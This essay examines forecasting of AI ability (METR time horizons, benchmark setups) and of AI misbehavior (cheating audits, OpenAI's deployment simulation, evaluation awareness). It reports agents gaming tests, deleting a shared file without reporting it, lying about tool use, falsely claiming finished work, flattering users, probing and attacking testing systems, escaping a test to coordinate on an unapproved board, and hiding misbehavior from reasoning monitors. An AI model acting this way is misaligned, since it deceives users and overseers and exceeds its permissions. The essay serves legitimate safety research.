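METR's update of November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon had been doubling every four months, and METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

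Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI models, its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning produced much of the progress in math and coding, but it is harder to use for a task like choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. The trend may therefore mostly describe work that developers can easily train models to do.

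### Why tenfold increases are not all alike

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in a reanalysis of METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ *t* with a flexible curve, fitted to the data and the same for all models. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. The new curve also predicted results better on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit.

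Increasing the horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours. Suppose β is 0.6 and difficulty rises only a tenth as fast between 3 and 30 minutes as on longer tasks. A model that completes half of 3-minute tasks would then complete about 45% of 30-minute tasks, so a slight improvement would raise its horizon to 30 minutes. A model with a 30-minute horizon would complete only about 12% of 5-hour tasks and would need ten times as much improvement to reach a 5-hour horizon.

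Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted their estimates of each model's overall ability (α) over time and rescaled them, the result nearly matched METR's graph. So METR's graph may be a better measure of overall ability than of the length of tasks models can complete. They also see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily with length beyond the tasks METR has tested, so extending the trend to tasks that take people weeks or months is risky.

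### Jagged profiles

Models often do well on some tasks and fail others that people find no harder. This jagged profile is the spread around the trend. Nguyen and Fithian include it by writing the difficulty of a task as

difficulty = f(log₂ *t*) + family effect + the task's own deviation

where *f* is their flexible curve and a family is a group of related tasks. Two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty for every model. A particular model can also be unexpectedly good or bad at a particular task. If METR's curve captured everything, and repeated attempts were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt for about 60% of tasks. The real figure was 83%.

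METR gives an example from GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who gave every such task a 50% chance would be right on average but have a squared error of 0.25 per attempt, no better than someone who knew nothing would do. Knowing which third each task belonged to would cut the error to about 0.08.

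Performance also varies widely on long tasks. According to Cotra, METR's set included 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably. Agents had also written imperfect versions of programs that would take people weeks or months, such as a web browser. A model can therefore fail some tasks well below its horizon and succeed at a few far above it.

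Getting better at one narrow skill can even raise a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's early results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included only six tasks of two to four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests, and that the model solved none of them. Training on such contests could have raised its horizon without making it much better at anything else.

The gaps are larger across different kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If both horizons double every 131 days, a horizon 100 times shorter than another is 6.6 doublings behind, or about 2.4 years.

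### Reliability and test setup

A high average score can also hide failures on tasks that are easy for people. Kelly et al. (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 easy questions, based on ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer correctly on repeated tries and on close variants of the question, the average fell to 86%.

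Models must therefore have failed some questions only on certain tries or in certain versions. A model with a random 3% chance of error on each try would answer 86% of questions correctly five times in a row, while one that always failed the same 3% of questions would do so for 97%. This difference matters to users who need dependable answers, but a single-try score can't reveal it. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text. Kelly et al. built the exam from known failures, so its error rates are probably higher than those for easy questions in general.

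ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. At about the same time, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on software tasks, so high overall ability did not predict how well models would do on the test. But by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, as ARC Prize confirmed in results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

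GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and got a perfect score on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Changing the setup therefore raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points, more than three times the gap between the two models on the standard setup. OpenAI also raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, by changing two settings so that the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history.

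Time horizons also depend on the setup. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. Under that restriction, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of only about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. A forecast of whether a model can do a task therefore needs to specify how the model will do the task.

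### The dispute over real work

Real work differs from METR's tasks in ways that make it harder for models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR's tasks have an average of 3.2 of the 16 signs of messiness METR rates, and none has more than 8. The tasks also have a clear scope, automatic scoring and little outside context. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying only on automatic tests.

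Coding agents at OpenAI show the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how these agents are speeding up the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a report on these findings, gives the agents' success rate as 79% on checking training runs but only 25% on complex code for running trained models. On research tasks of two to four hours, they succeeded 46% of the time without human help.

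Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data discredit the popular extrapolations. Naam used models' ECI scores to estimate their time horizons on METR's tasks. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models of September 2026, the projected horizon was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons on real work of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

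The best reply is that much of this gap comes from the comparison. Naam compares performance on real work with extrapolated horizons, not ones METR measured, and METR has long warned that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of a professional's job. The 80% threshold also makes a large difference. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably around two hours, roughly ten times their 80% horizon. That narrows the gap, but two hours is still well short of the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6 nine months earlier.

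Impossible tasks, which Naam lists among critics' objections, could explain more of it. Suppose that 15% of a company's requests can't succeed, perhaps because they leave out necessary information. To reach 80% overall, a model would have to complete 94% of the others. With β = 0.6, this would make the measured 80% horizon five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only a third shorter. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

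This reply accounts for the size of the gap better than for the slower growth. A fixed share of impossible tasks shortens the horizon but doesn't change how fast it doubles. Slower growth could mean that progress on clean tasks carries over poorly to messy ones, or that researchers give better agents harder work. Four months is also a short period, in which METR's trend since 2023 would predict only about one doubling. If real-work horizons keep pace with METR's trend, Naam's factor of 33 amounts to a delay of less than two years. If they don't, the gap will keep growing, and the trend on METR's tasks will become less useful for predicting real work.

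Other evidence doesn't yet settle the matter. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could have helped, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small METR trial, gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is direct evidence that a better model helped researchers, though on only one well-defined task.

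### Using the trend for a single task

The trend is still a reasonable starting point. With a doubling time of 131 days and β = 0.6, average success on tasks four times as long as today's horizon would rise from 23% to 62% in a year. If a company's tasks resemble METR's, this estimate could help it decide how many tasks of that length to plan on giving to AI agents.

A forecaster should adjust this estimate a lot when predicting performance on a single task. The most useful evidence is usually how current models do on that task or closely related ones, because part of what makes a task unusually hard is common to all models. If current models always fail a task well below their horizon, the forecaster should expect less from the next model than the average suggests. But ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to over 70% in eight months, so even consistent failure is weak evidence that models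 will keep failing a task for long.

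## Why is behavior harder to forecast than ability?

Forecasters can use the trend in overall ability as a rough starting point for the next model, but they have nothing comparable for behavior. Researchers count misbehavior in different ways and get very different numbers. How a model behaves also depends heavily on post-training choices that have little to do with its size or compute, and it changes with the software and people around the model. The worst failures are too rare to show up in most tests.

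### No agreed quantity to measure

Cheating has no standard definition, unlike loss or success on a programming test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of AI agents on cybersecurity exercises, where an agent can cheat by looking up a published solution. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and a study called Meerkat found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful attempts by 22 models on 23 tasks.

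Some of this gap comes from whether cheating is measured as a share of all attempts or only of passes. In Kouremetis's data, models passed 41.5% of their attempts, but only 26.1% without cheating. They therefore passed by cheating in 15.4% of all attempts, which is 37.1% of the passes. The choice of denominator can't explain the gap between 3.4% and 37.1%, which probably reflects differences in the models, the test conditions or how the auditors looked for cheating.

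Cheating is also hard to detect. Efroni (2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one. This makes the count of cheating more reliable, but it misses any other shortcuts the model takes.

There is also no good way to combine different kinds of misbehavior into one score. Models that do well on one ability benchmark usually do well on others, which is why Ruan and colleagues could summarize many scores with a few numbers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and no overall score. Developers rank differently from test to test. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's newest Gemini models cheated more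 than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, but were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

### Cheating rates without a scale trend

Gray Swan's cheating benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In one case, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

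Gray Swan tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

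Google's models alone cover most of the range of cheating rates. A forecaster who expected Gemini 4 Neon to cheat as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash would have been wrong by about 55 percentage points. Even within the Gemini 4 generation, Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. Smaller gaps deserve less weight because the estimates are rough. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

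The table doesn't prove that cheating is unrelated to scale, because two of the strongest current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, also cheat little, which could mean that cheating falls as ability rises. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend with capability in either direction in AISI's own cybersecurity tests, though every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, substantially shape how often it cheats.

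Some behaviors may still change predictably with scale when the training method stays the same, as toxicity did in the models Ganguli and colleagues studied. But developers keep changing their post-training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates each answer with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape how the model behaves.

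A small change in these weights can change which answer training favors. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has a weight of 30% and accuracy has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If approval has a weight of 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model toward flattery. A forecaster who knew only the model's size, data and compute could not predict this change.

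### The flattering update of April 2025

Something like this happened to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what went wrong.

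The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

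Before release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talked with the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it.

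OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against the vague unease of a few testers. It released the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try updates early. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good.

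The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and how much people use the product. OpenAI had trained the updated model to get thumbs-up ratings, so a good result could mean that the model had become more helpful or that it had learned to flatter users.

A direct test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem, since it was obvious within days of release. The case is therefore better evidence that OpenAI failed to measure the behavior than that nobody could have predicted it. But a developer can't write a test for every way a model might behave badly, and OpenAI acknowledged that its tests wouldn't catch everything.

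### The same model in different settings

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that tests of a model can't settle how a product built on it will behave. They write behavior as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the surrounding software (such as its prompt, memory and tools), and C is the context, including who uses it, for what and under whose oversight.

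In their example, two hospitals' systems use an identical model to advise on treatment. The first passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When someone asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers, while the second lists the patient information it lacks and waits for a reply. Because both systems use the same model, no test of the model alone could tell them apart.

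The argument is sound, but it shows only that S and C can change behavior, not how much they usually do. Vishwarupe and colleagues claim only that tests of a model can't support conclusions about a whole system unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference. A developer can hold S fixed by testing the model inside the finished product, and cover much of C by using real conversations.

The same argument applies to ability, since the setup also changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. But someone forecasting ability can pick the setup that gets the most out of the model and ignore the others. A forecast of behavior has to cover the settings in which people will actually use the model, including ones the developer hasn't imagined, as Microsoft found with its Bing chatbot in 2023. A model may also behave differently in a test if it recognizes that it is being tested.

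The same change of software can affect models differently, so researchers can't measure its effect on one model and assume it will apply to the next. Vishwarupe and colleagues collected 180 transcripts from three models in four setups. Raters who didn't know the setup scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check it. A prompt that asked for this kind of help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 in every setup and Llama 4 Scout did best as a plain chatbot. With about 15 transcripts for each combination of model and setup, the test could have missed small effects, but the difference between Claude and GPT-4o is too large to dismiss.

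Instructions not to cheat also work unevenly. Kouremetis first told agents to solve each task legitimately, then tried a stricter version that listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. A measure of how often models cheated fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but it rose in four of the 22 models. Each model made only 23 attempts under each instruction, so some of those increases may be due to chance. The agents that still cheated searched the web less and probed the test's own infrastructure more.

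An agent's behavior also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. The share that cheated was 94% when the teammate's cheat had succeeded, and still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

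When behavior spreads like this, a small error in estimating the rate of spread can cause a large error in the forecast. If each cheating agent leads an average of 0.9 others to cheat, one initial cheater results in about 10 cheating agents in total. If the average is 1.1, cheating can spread through most of the network. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal which case applies.

Agents have already misbehaved together outside such experiments. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

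### Rare failures

An ability score is an average, so one failure in a million attempts barely changes it. For behavior, that one failure may matter most. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen about 500 times a week.

A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of catching this failure. The developer would need about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance. If it found no failures in 10,000, it could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean as many as 150,000 failures a week.

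More tests of the same kind may not reveal a failure that occurs only under unusual conditions. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI saw this behavior only because of its mistake, but ordinary users also give models impossible tasks by accident.

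Past incidents are little help in estimating how often serious failures happen. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's catalogue of cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, lists 44 incidents, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. These are too few to show a trend, especially as they involve different models and settings. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has a much larger collection of 3,607 user reports, 121 of which an AI classifier rated as severe. But nobody has verified the reports, and there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

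### Do developers choose how their models behave?

Behavior is harder to forecast than ability, even though developers decide how they want a model to behave. OpenAI, for example, describes the behavior it wants in a document called the Model Spec and trains its models to follow it. A developer can decide that its next model should be polite, but it can't simply decide that the model will prove a famous conjecture.

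Much of this is true. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so knowing who made a model would have helped a forecaster considerably. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. OpenAI removed the flattery within a few days of learning about it.

But developers choose behavior only indirectly, through training data and reward signals, and these can have effects nobody wanted. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update. Google is also unlikely to have wanted a model that cheats in 62.8% of runs. Reinforcement learning can reward a model when its code passes the tests, regardless of how the model got it to pass, so a developer that trains for ability may get cheating as a side effect.

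A developer's intentions are therefore a good guide mainly to the behaviors it measures and trains for. We can safely predict that a model will be polite in ordinary conversations, because the developer can check this thousands of times before release and correct it if necessary. Intentions are a much weaker guide to how a model will act when a task is impossible or when other agents are cheating, unless the developer has tested those situations too.

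## Can rates of misbehavior be forecast before release?

Developers can estimate how often a finished model will misbehave in ordinary use, in many cases to within a factor of two. But many rates change little from one model to the next, so these estimates have not been clearly more accurate than assuming the rates will stay the same. Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size, so forecasting them requires measuring how close the model comes to failing.

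### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI, gives a new model conversations that real users had with the previous one. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
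4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader that checks for each known misbehavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Suppose a user once asked the old model to look up a train time. The new model answers the same request, and the grader checks whether the new model made up a search result. If the grader flags 400 of 200,000 replies produced this way, the forecast is 200 per 100,000 replies.

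Developers usually test models on prompts they chose for being difficult or for having caused trouble before. Such prompts show how a model behaves in difficult cases, but not how often ordinary users will run into a problem, so the sample has to be random.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as lying about tool use. They used GPT-5 only as a starting point, so they had forecasts for the other three models.

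The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore couldn't have adjusted the new forecasts to fit the results, but it registered them after the release.

### Direction and size of the changes

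OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine kinds of forbidden content, so it could be compared with the simulation on 27 changes over three releases. In 13 of these, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviors, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes that large.

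The gap between 92% and 54% somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to those test prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times out of 10. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

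A forecast of the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, which means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
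| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| False claims of finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is impressive, because the rate tripled and the forecast was off by only 4%. But the simulation missed large increases in the last two behaviors. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two for 15 of the 20 behaviors, compared with 13 for a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

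The simulation did not beat the previous model's rates overall, which was its main test (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the number of cases they later counted, a rule that gives common behaviors the most weight. Three behaviors largely decided the result. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools and lost slightly more on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking then put it clearly behind overall.

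Because of a clerical error, the team first entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The simulation had a better average score than the no-change forecast with the wrong number (p = 0.20), but a worse score once the number was corrected. A test that depends this much on a few behaviors can't show that either method is generally better.

The simulation did better than a forecast of no change on the behaviors whose rates changed substantially, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those. Before release, a developer knows only which changes the simulation predicts, not which will happen. For eight behaviors, the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and it got the direction of the change right for five of them. A forecast of a large change is therefore a good reason to investigate,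 but weak evidence that the change will happen.

### Why the calculator forecast failed

GPT-5.1 was the first model to show calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. When Williams and colleagues later simulated its release, they found the behavior in their audit, even though the conversations they replayed came from GPT-5. The method can therefore reveal a new kind of misbehavior before users see it, though this is one example and the behavior was fairly common.

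The forecast rate of calculator hacking for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, whereas a forecast of no change would have been about 3 times too low. Chance can't explain a miss this large, because averaging over hundreds of thousands of conversations removes most random error.

To find the cause, the team ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations from after the release. Because the users' requests were the same, any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared these results with those from GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of the change in conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviors would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulated environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator forecast.

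Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating the replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses, which they have since corrected. Engineers can fix a fault like this more readily than an error caused by unpredictable users. A developer can also look for such faults in advance by simulating the old model on its own conversations. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the next model.

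This check also allows a fairer comparison between models, because much of the error is common to both simulations. The simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 56.0. The simulation of GPT-5.4 gave 36.5. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate suggests a fall of 35%, while comparing the two simulated rates suggests a fall of 3%. The real rate rose by 13%. OpenAI now reports the difference between two simulations.

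Some error would remain even in a perfect simulation, because rates drift while a model is in use. For a typical behavior, the rate varied more during a single model's release than from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to its system prompts between releases may explain part of this.

Outsiders still have little evidence of how well the method works in regular use. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would falsely claim to have finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and produce forbidden sexual content about 40% more often, in 0.07% of replies rather than 0.05%. But it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. It plans to make such checks possible for future models.

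### Simulating agents that use tools

A coding agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each use can change files or contact outside services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

OpenAI instead has a second language model simulate the tools' responses. To keep them realistic, this model can consult the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time of that run, a database of past tool responses, and outside services that it can read but not change. Williams and colleagues then showed a third model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The third model chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model could consult none of these sources, and 49.5% of the time when it could consult all of them. Random guessing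 would be wrong 50% of the time.

OpenAI used this method to simulate GPT-5.6 Sol working for its own staff. The simulation predicted more serious misbehavior than with GPT-5.5, such as deleting data without approval or getting around security controls. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model in actual internal use. This is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents. However, some of the replayed tasks came from staff using a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not made entirely in advance.

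### Whether models recognize the test

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently, perhaps better, than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and OpenAI reports that it has affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

Ordinary tests are easy for a model to recognize. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

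A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested during a task. So the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one, so replaying real conversations largely avoids this kind of reasoning in chat tests.

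It has worked less well for the newest coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so some of the gap between 9.6% and 0.76% may be due to differences between models rather than between simulated and real tasks.

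Astra misbehaved seriously in 34 of the simulated tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73, a gap too large to be chance. Leaving out every task in which either model showed awareness hardly changed the result, with Astra still receiving 57% fewer serious flags. However, this check covers only awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. The monitor that counts misbehavior relies on this reasoning, so Astra may appear to have improved partly because its misbehavior is harder to detect.

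Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same difficulty when it tested Astra. The model expressed awareness of being tested in 41% and 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it measured were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Awareness of being tested could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since the model might attack only targets it correctly believes to be fake. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope, and it often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was simulated. AISI could not tell how much this influenced the attacks.

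### Failures too rare to sample

A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 9.5% chance (1 − e^−0.1) of catching a failure that occurs once in 10 million. If the developer did see one, the estimated rate would be one in a million, ten times too high. OpenAI puts the limit of its simulation at about one case in 200,000 messages.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how likely a failure was, even if none occurred. They call the chance that a prompt produces a particular behavior the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that leads to a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries will almost always look safe in a single try, but researchers can still measure its risk by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

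Much of the risk often comes from a few of the worst prompts, so a forecaster needs to know how bad the worst prompt becomes as the number of prompts grows. This is a problem for extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score that rises with *p*:

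ψ = −log(−log *p*)

If the Gumbel pattern holds, the share of prompts that score above ψ, written S(ψ), follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is high enough:

log S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here *a* is negative, and the researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of *n* prompts should score about as high as the level that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/*n* gives

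ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore raises the worst score by the same amount, which is the same as multiplying −log *p* by a constant. In this invented example, the constant is 0.6:

| Number of prompts | −ln *p* for the worst prompt | Chance that it produces the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 2.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.16 | 12% |

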